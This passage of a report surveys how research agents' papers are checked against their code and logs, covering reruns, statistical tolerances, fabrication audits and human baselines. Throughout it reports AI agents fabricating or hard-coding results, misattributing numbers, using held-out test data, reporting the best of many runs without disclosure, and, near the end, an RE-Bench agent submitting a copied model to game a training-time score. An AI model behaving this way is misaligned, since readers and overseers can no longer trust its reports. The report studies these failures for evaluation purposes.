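
1. It traces every reported number to the execution that produced it.
2. It checks the procedure, the data and the scale of the experiment against the target.
3. It compares the agent's measurement with the published value.
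4. If the records don't settle a claim, it writes its own scoring script and recomputes the metric from the saved outputs.

The auditor gives a score from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction. If the auditor reports a serious violation, such as a number that is hard-coded or copied from the paper, the scoring program sets the score to zero. The auditor does not rerun the experiment.

Distrusting the agents' reports was sensible. Out of 400 possible successes, the agents claimed 128 and the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the auditor confirmed 10. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 and the auditor confirmed 27, so agents can also miss their own successes.

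Three human graders divided up the 396 runs that had started and scored them without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor agreed with them on which runs had succeeded at an F1 of 0.82. If the humans, like the auditor, counted about 73 successes, the two lists would share about 60 runs, and each would contain about 13 that the other lacked. That level of agreement is good enough for comparing agents but not for deciding whether a particular paper passes. We don't know how often two humans would have agreed, because no run had two graders.

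RECLAIM tests agents on published papers, as does PaperBench, an earlier benchmark from OpenAI. The same method can also check an agent's own paper if the agent's reported result replaces the published one. However, the checker then has to choose the claims and tolerances, and should do so before seeing any rerun. RECLAIM's auditor also has a transcript recorded by the benchmark's software, which is stronger evidence than an agent's own log.

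### Running the code again

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reruns the agent's code as a separate stage. Agents have to reimplement 20 papers from ICML 2024 without using the authors' code, and each submission must include a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs all the experiments. When the agent has finished, the benchmark copies its submission to a fresh virtual machine with one GPU and runs the script for up to 12 hours.

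An LLM judge then grades the submission against a long list of requirements, covering the code, whether the experiments ran, and whether the results match the paper's. It checks the results using the rerun's log and the files that the rerun created or changed, so a result that the agent typed into a file during its own attempt gets no credit. The clean machine also exposes unlisted dependencies, such as a package that the agent installed by hand.

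A program that makes up its results can still pass a rerun on a fresh machine. The Kimi Code program in ResearchArena, which added random variation to benchmark results written into the code, would run anywhere and return roughly the same numbers. Recording how long the rerun takes, and whether it loads the data and trains a model, would help detect this. PaperBench's scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that few of them included much training.

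PaperBench also has a cheaper version that grades the code without running it. For OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so reading the code is a poor substitute for running it.

AI agents are now good at the mechanical part of rerunning a paper's code. *CORE-Bench* (2024) gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to run the code and answer questions about the output. In the hardest version, the agent gets no instructions beyond the paper's own README file. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark, and several other agents solved 38. CORE-Bench is therefore largely saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best agents by accuracy.

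Twenty of the original tasks had a shortcut, such as an old output file containing the answer, so an agent could report the right number without running anything. A checker should therefore delete all old results before rerunning an agent's code. The scaffold also affects how many tasks an agent solves. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort solved 95% of the tasks in Codex but only 51% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent.

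CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code its developers could run. RECLAIM has no such filter, and the best agent it tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of the papers for which code, data and trained models were all available. When no code was available, the best agent was Muse Spark 1.2, which reproduced 15%. RECLAIM left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so stronger agents might do much better. For seven papers, a released configuration file or model description contradicted the paper. A rerun may therefore fail because the checking agent falls short or because the release is badly documented.

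Meng and colleagues found similar ambiguity when they reran programs written by research agents. For four older systems, the reported score matched the rerun in 30 of 48 papers. In some of the 18 failures, the agent had reported a better number from another stage of its work. But several programs crashed because a helper file was missing, one system had used a modified copy of the scoring program, and two programs skipped their tuning stage because a setting had a different value on the new machine. It makes sense to record a failure as "not regenerated" until someone has found the cause.

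### How close is close enough?

A machine-learning program's random choices depend on a number called the seed, so rerunning the program with a new seed usually gives a slightly different result. Someone who decides how large a difference to accept after seeing that result can pass or fail almost any paper.

*CORE-Bench* ran each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the results of 95% of further runs. Only 17 of its 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, so it rarely needed the interval. With three runs, the interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean, so it accepts answers with large errors.

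Meng and colleagues ran each scoring program five times and used a different rule:

tolerance = the larger of 1% and 3 × standard deviation ÷ |mean|

If results are normally distributed, about 5% of honest single-run results would fall outside the limit of three standard deviations, because the standard deviation is estimated from only five runs. If it were known exactly, only 0.3% would. The higher rate may be one reason why the team traced some of its failures to random variation of 2–3%.

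When both the paper and the rerun used several seeds, a t-test is more suitable. Suppose a paper reports an average accuracy of 81.4% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A rerun with three new seeds averages 80.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

standard error of the difference = √(0.6² ÷ 3 + 0.7² ÷ 3) ≈ 0.53

t = (81.4 − 80.3) ÷ 0.53 ≈ 2.1

With three seeds on each side, the critical value at the 5% level is about 2.8. The gap is below that, so it isn't evidence of misreporting.

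It is not much evidence of accurate reporting either. The 95% confidence interval for the real difference runs from about −0.4 to 2.6 points, so the paper's number could be exactly right or two points too high. If the real difference were 1.1 points, this test would detect it only about 35% of the time. The difference would have to be about 2 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time, and many machine-learning papers claim improvements smaller than that. Detecting a 1.1-point difference 80% of the time would take seven seeds on each side.

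With this much noise, selective reporting could easily go undetected. If an agent ran ten seeds and reported the best three, the average would rise by about 0.7 points, and a three-seed rerun would usually miss the inflation. The logs would reveal the selection if they included all ten runs.

Rerunning the code with the agent's own seeds is a much stricter test than using new ones. On the same hardware and software, many programs will then return exactly the same number, so even a gap of 0.1 needs an explanation. New seeds are still useful because they show whether the result depends on lucky seeds.

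If a paper reports 40 independent results and each is tested at the 5% level, about two correct results would fail by chance. The checker should choose beforehand the few results that matter most and set a stricter threshold for calling any of the others wrong. The tolerance also has to suit the claim. If a competing method scored 80.9%, the reported 81.4% beats it and the rerun's 80.3% does not, even though the t-test finds no significant difference between the reported and rerun scores.

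### Nondeterminism, paid APIs and expensive training

Runs with the same seed can still give different results, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time and the small rounding differences can grow during training. Different hardware and software versions can also change the result. Meng and colleagues excluded one of their five tasks from the score check because its score included running time, which depends on the machine. In RECLAIM, 76 runs followed the right procedure but gave results outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues could not separate agents' mistakes from the effects of seeds and hardware, because no human had reproduced the papers on the same machines.

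If an experiment sends requests to a company's model through a paid API, nobody can repeat it once the company changes or withdraws the model. RECLAIM excludes papers that need a paid API, mainly to keep costs predictable. This is a significant gap for agents' papers, since an agent may well choose to experiment on a commercial language model. The best remedy is to save every request and response, with the date and exact model version. A checker can then recompute all the metrics from the stored responses and repeat a small sample of the requests while the model is still available.

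When training is expensive, a checker may have to choose which experiments to rerun. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent from Google that spends an average of $3,765 and two to three days on a paper. Rerunning only the final experiments would cost less, but running them with seven seeds might not. RECLAIM tests the cheapest experiment that still supports a paper's central claim, with a limit of 96 hours on an H100 graphics processor. That comes to at most $192 at the team's assumed rate of $2 an hour, and the average attempt cost $12.21.

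If the agent saved its trained model, a checker can also rerun only the evaluation. This shows that the model gets the reported score, but not that the agent trained it as described. The checker can also rerun a random sample of the results, which the agent can't predict, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 4 of a paper's 40 numbers are wrong, checking five at random would find at least one of the errors only 43% of the time.

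### ScientistTwo's four checks

Nam and colleagues applied four audit checks developed by Meng and colleagues to papers by ScientistTwo, which ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8.

- **Scores:** does running the code again return the reported scores?
- **Specification violations:** does the code break the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the scoring program?
- **References:** does every cited work exist?
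- **Method against code:** does the paper describe the algorithm that the code implements?

The audit relies mostly on scholarly databases to check references, and uses language models to look for rule violations and compare the method with the code. ScientistTwo also has separate agents that look for and remove the last three kinds of fault before the paper is final. The team ran the audit with and without these agents.

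| Check | Without correction | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Papers whose scores match the rerun | 50 of 50 | 49 of 49 |
| Papers whose code breaks the rules | 1 of 50 | 0 of 49 |
| False references | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| Papers whose method matches the code | 39 of 50 | 49 of 49 |

The first column is more informative. Rerunning the code reproduced every score, but 11 of the 50 papers described a method that the code did not implement, and a check that only reran the code would have passed those 11.

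The perfect scores in the second column are less surprising, because the system had already corrected its papers for the same faults that the audit looked for. This is a reasonable way to improve papers, but it makes the audit a weaker test of the system. Even without this overlap, no failures in 49 papers would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of up to 7%. When a paper's description of the method didn't match the code, the correcting agent rewrote the paper and left the code alone. The corrected description is accurate, but the method it describes may be simpler and less original, so reviewers should judge novelty only after the correction.

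Language models are also inconsistent at checking code. In the earlier audit by Meng and colleagues, one agent's program rearranged the values in a table to inflate its score, and the audit marked this as a violation. Another agent's program did the same but passed, because only two of the five model judges flagged it.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested an AI auditor that read scientific programs alongside a description of what they should do. It flagged 62% of the defective programs and 20% of the correct ones. If 20 programs in 100 were defective, it would flag about 12 of those and 16 correct ones, so most of its warnings would be false. The real error rates may be slightly lower, because the benchmark's tolerances are too tight and it may have labeled some correct programs defective. Someone still has to confirm each warning, for example by running the suspicious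 function on an input with a known answer.

### MechEvalAgent's three checks

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator based on Claude Code that both reads and runs a project's code. They tried it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the inner parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Agents carried out 20 of the projects, and people wrote the other 10. The evaluator works through checklists on three subjects.

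*Coherence* covers whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. In one project, the agent isolated a set of network components that was supposed to perform a task. The components retained −4.2% of the network's performance, but the agent concluded that this "strongly supports" its hypothesis.

*Reproducibility* covers whether the code runs and whether a second agent, which can't see the original report, gets the same results. A separate agent compares the two sets of results. In one project, the original correlation was 0.66 and the repeat gave 0.72. The difference arose because the original code used only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed, while the second agent followed the written instructions and used them all. Rerunning the original code would have returned 0.66 again and would not have exposed this discrepancy.

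*Generalisation* covers whether the finding holds for another model or new data, and whether the method works on a related task. This goes beyond checking the reported numbers and is harder to grade. The human experts thought some of the evaluator's tests were too superficial to show that a finding held for a new model.

Experts using the same checklists found 87 problems in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the experts had missed. Its verdicts agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time. When it could not run the code or could read only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on an agent's project.

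Some of the 51 extra problems are probably not real. The team ran the evaluator three times and counted a problem if any run reported it, which catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. Three of the study's authors served as the experts, one per project, and rated the evaluator's judgments above 4.7 out of 5. That is encouraging, but ratings from independent experts would be more convincing. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one item on the reproducibility checklist, but some items are minor, such as whether the code contains duplication.

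The experts also caught 20 problems that the evaluator missed. In one, an agent reported +0.13 as the average over a whole task, but the value came from the translation part alone. Tracing the number to its run would have exposed this error without running the code.

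## How do an agent's reported results come apart from what it did?

An agent can report an experiment that never ran, attach a real number to the wrong experiment, describe a method that its code does not contain, let test data influence development, or report only its best run. In the most detailed audit of 2026 agents, pure invention was less common than reports that roughly matched what the agent had done but got the details or the source of a number wrong.

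### Five kinds of failure

**Fabrication.** One paper submitted to Agents4Science reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, defined as the share of attempts in which the system reached its goal in time. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an audit of agents' papers, traced the figure to a script that added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 without counting any attempts.

An agent can report a real number but misstate what it measures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an agent that reported the baseline's score, 0.9992, as the score of its proposed method. In another paper, the agent reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many gates of a certain kind, but the matching entry in its files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

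An agent may report methods that its code did not carry out. One agent claimed 400 rounds of training when its logs recorded 320, and another described a term in a physical model that its final simulation never applied. The code can also implement the right method incorrectly. *VeriLoop* describes a script that divided the errors within each segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset. This made every error measure wrong, but the program finished normally and logged the wrong values, so tracing the reported numbers to the log would not have revealed the mistake.

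**Data leakage** happens when information from the test data reaches the model, or the person or agent choosing between models, before the test. One example is The AI Scientist's language models that could see upcoming text.

**Selective reporting.** An agent runs the same experiment many times and reports the best result as if it were typical.

An agent can also write a faulty check that misleads it about whether it has finished. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script ran them at only one. The agent then wrote a program that checked for completed experiments against the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent kept trusting it in later reviews.

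### Two benchmarks and their failure rates

*MLR-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, had agents propose and carry out machine-learning projects. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, it found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure includes results that were invalid for reasons other than fabrication, and the agents tested are now old.

*Into the Unknown* tested nine agents from 2026 on 15 unpublished research directions. Ten scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, proposed the directions and set the conditions a good paper would have to meet. The agents received these conditions in advance, had no time limit, and could return to unfinished work up to five times.

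An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, then compared each of the 135 papers with its code and logs. It graded each paper four times against about 18 integrity criteria on average, and a paper passed only if it met all of them. Twenty-one papers passed: 11 of the 15 by GPT-6 Astra, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. None of the papers by the other six agents passed (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3).

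| Problem | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out test data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

A paper could have several of these problems. Every agent used held-out data during development at least once, including GPT-6 Astra.

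The pass rate is low partly because a paper must meet every criterion to pass. An agent that met each of 18 criteria 90% of the time, independently, would meet all of them in only 15% of its papers. If a paper needed to meet only 90% of the criteria, 31 of the 135 papers would pass. But the other six agents would still have no passes, because each of their papers had many faults.

The choice of judge is a bigger concern, because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, also wrote the papers that scored best. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers under the same criteria. Opus passed 12 of them, while Astra had passed 6. The two judges disagreed on eight papers, and Opus passed seven of those. If both were equally strict, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence that Opus is more lenient is stronger for individual criteria, where it recorded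 significantly fewer failures.

Both judges rated OpenAI's agents highest and the open-weight agents lowest, so this ordering doesn't depend on an OpenAI model doing the judging. The number of passes varies with the judge, and nobody has established which judge is more accurate. Lee and colleagues compared their judge with human scientists, but the scientists assessed whether the papers met the research goal and how good they were, and did not check the numbers against the logs.

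### What FabScore counts as fabrication

FabScore gives a coding agent a paper and its code. The agent lists the paper's reported results, looks for contradictions in the code and logs, runs the code where necessary, and gives each result a verdict. Chen and colleagues applied it to 6,978 results in 144 papers. FabScore verified 50.0% of the results, could not check 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

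The definition of fabrication is much broader here than elsewhere in this report. It covers any contradiction between the paper and the code, the data or the results, whether or not the agent invented anything. There are three types:

- *data fabrication* (99 results), where the code uses different data from those described;
- *experiment fabrication* (1,174), where the code does not carry out the experiment described;
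- *result fabrication* (206), where the reported value differs from the one the experiment produced.

In the study, 85.9% of the 206 result fabrications contradicted the run's own saved logs or files. In one FARS paper, for example, the agent reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where its results file recorded 2.2. Result fabrications made up only 3% of all the results, so the widely quoted 85.9% does not mean that most of agents' results are false. Some of the fabrications may be misattributions, because FabScore does not separate a number taken from the wrong run from one that never existed.

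The second figure, 44.6%, is the share of the 1,174 experiment fabrications in which hard-coded or simulated values replaced part of the experiment. Most of the others involved a wrong formula (24.0%) or steps that differed from the description (18.8%). These errors are serious, but an agent could make them without inventing anything.

These figures suggest that about 588 results were clearly invented, which is 8.4% of all results and 40% of what FabScore calls fabrication. About 524 of them were hard-coded or simulated values, and the other 64 were made-up data that the paper presented as real. The estimate is rough because a language model sorted the causes. It also leaves out any inventions among the 206 result fabrications.

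The rates vary widely by source.

| Source | Results verified | Could not be checked | "Fabricated" | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, 2024 models | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Bench's own agent, 2025 models | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
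| FARS, 2026 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

FabScore found a fabrication rate of 11.7% in accepted Agents4Science papers and 53.6% in rejected ones, but more than two-thirds of the accepted papers' results could not be checked. Among the results that could be checked, the rates were 37% for accepted papers and 64% for rejected ones, a much smaller but still clear difference.

Six AI researchers, working in pairs, reviewed FabScore's findings on 30 papers and confirmed 142 of the 144 faults it reported, so a reported fault is very likely to be real. However, a version that used Codex instead of Claude Code reported 337 faults in the same papers, and the researchers confirmed 270. If both versions divided the papers into results in a similar way, the Claude Code version used for the main audit found at most about half of the faults. The audit's overall rate of 21.2% is therefore probably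 too low.

The figure for FARS may also be too low. The human reviewers recruited by Tang and colleagues flagged 28% of the FARS papers they read, though they also looked for other problems, such as invented references.

### Real numbers from the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wanted to know whether unsupported numbers in agents' papers were invented or misattributed. In October 2026, they hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions, using the papers and files from *Into the Unknown*. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could open other files.

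| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable: the files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source: the value belongs to something else | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a result, such as a chosen setting | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real values from the wrong source. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already approved. After correcting for this, the team estimated the share at 81%.

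Some agents reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single training run as the average of three. Others took a number from a different dataset or model. The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented, since some came from earlier publications and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing and not saved them.

The judge's verdicts on all 135 papers fit this pattern. Papers failed the criteria about matching the code 52% of the time and the criteria about tracing numbers 38% of the time, but they failed the criterion against hard-coded values only 1% of the time.

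The labels are fairly reliable. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 94%, after the first had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. The second annotator had already chosen the corrected label in all four cases. When the first annotator relabelled 20 numbers, 5 labels changed, all to "wrong source", so the study may slightly understate misattribution. But both annotators were on the team, and all the papers came from one benchmark in the computational sciences.

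Reporting a baseline's score as the method's own can do as much damage as inventing a score, because either can mislead a reader into adopting the method. The study can't establish whether the mistakes were accidental. Checking which way they skew the results could help, since careless errors should make a result look worse about as often as better.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents insert values directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them. An agent could still choose the wrong entry, but a checker could see which entry it chose.

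### A checker that uses decoys

In this study, 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers passed the obvious automatic test, which is to search the agent's files for each number in the paper. In one paper, the agent reported a result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in its files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around the number. It uses fixed rules and no language model.

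1. It takes each number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, together with the nearby words. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It searches the result files for values that round to that number. It ignores code, notes and the paper itself, because a number the agent wrote there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
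3. It scores how well the words around each match fit the words in the paper.
4. It repeats the search with ten nearby false values, called decoys.
5. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

The score is:

score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in both contexts × words in the paper's context)

Suppose the sentence in the paper has nine relevant words, the file entry has four, and they share three. Together they have ten distinct words, so the score is 3 ÷ √90, or 0.32. In a real case, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a chain. The checker found the value 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a score of 0.38, and no decoy scored as high.

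The decoys guard against coincidental matches. If the paper reports 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. In a file with many similar results and labels, several of these values may fit the sentence as well as the reported one. The match is then weak evidence, so the checker does not issue a certificate.

The word score and the decoys prevent different mistakes. The word score alone approved 103 numbers, of which 95 were traceable. With the decoys added, the checker approved 85, of which 78 were traceable, so about 92% of approved numbers were traceable in both cases. But when the team tested the checker on deliberately wrong values, the word score alone approved 18.9% of them and the full checker only 1.3%. The decoys therefore matter most when an agent invents a number that happens to resemble a real one.

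### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker is usually right when it certifies a number, but it certifies only about 23% of results. The breakdown below shows what would happen to 100 results at the rates the team measured on papers set aside for the final test.

| | Traceable | Not traceable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Not certified | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

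Of the 77 results the checker did not certify, 44 (57%) were correct. The checker often misses a correct number because the sentence contains several numbers or because the file gives it a vague label. It can reduce manual checking, but it isn't reliable enough to support an accusation of misconduct against an agent.

A language model can help with the remaining results. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Among numbers that the team had not used for tuning, the checker and the model both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. A person could therefore start by checking the numbers that at least one of them rejected.

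Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 complete submissions. On average, it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5's 14% was surprising because the benchmark's judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge checks only two or three number-tracing criteria per paper, so the agent may have reported its main results correctly and been less careful with the rest.

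The team attributes the gap between agents to how traceable their numbers are, because the checker recognised about half of the traceable numbers in the labelled sample both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents. This argument is weak because the sample took a similar proportion of certified numbers from every paper, which would make the agents look alike even if the checker worked much better on some of them. The checker evidently does work better on some agents. To certify 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers at its usual precision, the checker must find at least 70% of that agent's traceable numbers, about twice its average. Some of the gap may reflect clearer labels in the OpenAI agents' files.

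### The best of ten runs

Selective reporting can produce an apparent improvement from chance alone. Suppose an agent trains the same model ten times, the runs differ only by luck, and their scores follow a normal distribution. The probability that all ten scores fall below some value *x* is

P(best score < *x*) = Φ(*x*)¹⁰

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that one run falls below *x*, with *x* measured in standard deviations from the mean. Averaging over this distribution puts the expected best score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

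| Equal runs | Expected excess of the best over the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, reporting the best of ten runs adds about 1.1 points to the score of a method that has not improved.

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset makes this worse. If an agent tests on four datasets with independent noise and picks the run with the highest average, that average is too high by 0.77 standard deviations, because a run that was lucky on one dataset was probably not lucky on the others. If it picks the best run for each dataset separately, the average is too high by 1.54 standard deviations.

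Agents did this in InnovationEval, an evaluation from the research organisation Epoch AI. The evaluation, described in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), required recent frontier models to discover a machine-learning technique that improved performance as much as one from a recent human paper. The models had never seen the paper, whose technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments.

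Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. The transcripts indicate that the agents knew they were doing this. When the evaluators removed the selection that fell outside the task, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Trying many versions is a normal part of research, but using the same score to choose the best version and to report its performance is a problem. An agent can instead choose on one set of data and test the winner once on another, or rerun the winner with new seeds. If the original runs differed only by chance, the winner's new average should fall back to the mean of all the runs. The baseline also needs the same number of attempts.

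A single excellent run is good evidence that an agent can reach that level, but it is a poor guide to what a user should expect from one attempt. *ResearchGym* (2026), for example, reports that an agent once beat the published solution to a task from an ICML 2025 spotlight paper but could not do so reliably.

### What reviewers can find without the logs

In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), Luo and colleagues tested how well an auditor could detect such hidden faults in the work of two research agents. The auditor's verdicts were correct 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript, and 81.5% when it also had the artifacts. The test cases were balanced between flawed and sound ones, so reading only the manuscript was barely better than guessing. The researchers induced some of the flaws themselves, and natural ones might be easier or harder to detect.

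FabScore found 1,027 fabrications in 38 papers, of which the AI reviewers at Agents4Science noticed only 142 (13.8%). They did best when the data were wrong (51.9%) and worst when the code did not carry out the described experiment (10.2%). When they noticed a fabrication, it was usually because two parts of the paper contradicted each other.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) compared two AI judges on 50 runs that experts had labelled. A judge that read the transcript in one pass found 63.5% of the failures, while one that could also open files and run code found 80.7%. But the second judge also had a detailed rubric and an automatic quality check, so access to the files may explain only part of the difference.

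### The shadow evaluations found honest reports

The amount of misreporting found varies across audits and agents. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs of their shadow evaluations and found no significant misreporting in the final papers. Their main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, but in *Into the Unknown* that model failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of ResearchArena papers that did not match their artifacts ranged from 5% to 77%, depending on the agent.

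The results for Claude Opus 4.8 may differ mainly because the standards differed. *Into the Unknown* fails a paper for one unmet criterion, such as an incorrect number of training rounds, while a person reading logs for serious deception might consider the same error minor or miss it. The agents also used different scaffolds, and in the shadow evaluations the main agent caught five false reports from its subagents before they reached the paper. Two honest papers are very little evidence about how often the agent misreports, since at the 95% level they are compatible with misreporting in up to 84% of its papers.

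The expert graders still saw signs of selection in the research itself. In a review quoted by R&D World, David Africa wrote that the results in one paper "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Even if an agent describes such choices accurately, its conclusion can still depend on them.

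## How should an agent be compared with human researchers?

Whether an agent beats human researchers depends heavily on how much time each side gets and how many attempts count. In a 2024 comparison, agents were far ahead of experts after two hours but far behind them after 32 hours. Newer agents have outscored people in several studies, but they usually had many more attempts than the people or started from the people's finished work.

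### Three human baselines

| Human baseline | What a win for the agent means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts attempt the same task within a budget | The agent does this task better than these people under these limits | Experts' time is expensive, so studies use few people and short tasks |
| The published result on the problem | The agent can improve on what the authors reported | The authors may have stopped once they had a good paper, and the agent may know their answer |
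| A research team's own parallel work | The agent could have taken over this project | Such projects are hard to find, and the team has usually spent far longer on the question |

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues compare agents with human teams working in parallel, but the agents had far less time. The two rejections show that the agent could not replace the team in that time, but they don't show which would get more done in a day. The graders also scored only the agents' papers, because they could not fairly grade their own, so there are no human scores on the same form.

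Researchers can also judge an agent's decisions against those of a human team. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research context comparable to the one the human authors had and measured how closely the agents' choices matched theirs. The agents often failed to recover the key decisions. This comparison shows where agents and people diverge, but an agent's decision isn't necessarily worse because it differs from the human one.

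### RE-Bench

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, released RE-Bench in November 2024. It gave agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning engineering tasks:

- speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model;
- write a fast GPU program for a particular calculation;
- repair a language model with corrupted embeddings, the numbers that represent words;
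- use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run;
- build a language model without some of the usual operations;
- train GPT-2, an old language model, to answer questions better;
- write a scaffold that helps a language model solve programming-contest problems.

In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, METR's Neev Parikh explained how the tasks were designed. People should be able to make some progress quickly but still have room to improve after eight hours. The solutions should not be all over the internet, and no task should need more than eight GPUs.

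The tasks have different units, so RE-Bench converts each result to a common scale:

normalised score = (score − starting score) ÷ (reference score − starting score)

Everyone receives a working but mediocre solution, which sets the starting score. The task's developers prepare a strong solution, which sets the reference score. Suppose the starting solution has an error of 2.0 and the reference has an error of 1.5. An agent that reduces the error to 1.6 scores 0.8, and one that beats the reference scores more than 1.

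With a two-hour budget, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. The agents ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, so these results are out of date, but comparing agents and experts at several time budgets is still a useful method.

"Four times as high" exaggerates the difference, because the ratio depends on where zero is set on the scale. In the example above, normalised scores of 0.4 and 0.1 correspond to errors of 1.80 and 1.95.

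### How pooling attempts can change the winner

The experts' 32-hour score is the best of four eight-hour attempts, so no expert worked for 32 hours. The agents' time was also split into shorter runs, and the highest score counted. This method is called *best-of-k*, where *k* is the number of attempts.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent's half-hour runs score 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Experts average 0.10 after two hours and 0.55 after eight, with a standard deviation of 0.60 at eight hours. If all scores are normally distributed, the expected results are as follows.

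| Total budget | Agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.40 (best of 4 runs) | 0.10 (one attempt) |
| 8 hours | 0.51 (best of 16) | 0.55 (one attempt) |
| 32 hours | 0.60 (best of 64) | 1.17 (best of 4) |

These numbers reproduce the RE-Bench pattern, although nobody in the example learns anything after the eighth hour. The experts score higher than the agent at 32 hours only because their scores vary more, which makes the best of four much better than the average. A company that can hire only one expert should expect a score of 0.55, which is lower than the agent's result from 64 runs. Real experts who kept working for 32 hours might do better or worse than the best of four.

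The choice also affects agents' scores. In the example, a single half-hour run scores 0.25, less than half of what 16 runs achieve together. The podcast's host said in the introduction to the interview that the leading models were between the 10th and 40th percentile of experts at eight hours, and that taking the best of several independent runs improved their position considerably.

Best-of-k also requires a way to tell which attempt is best. This is easy in RE-Bench because, as Starace and colleagues point out, agents can call a scoring program on most of the tasks. If an agent wrote 64 papers on an open question, a person would have to read them all to find the best one, and the budget should include that person's time.

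Even a scoring program needs some supervision. Parikh described an agent that had to reduce training time. It skipped the training and submitted a copy of the reference model with a few changes, which met the task's formal criteria with a training time of zero.

### Equal hours or equal money?

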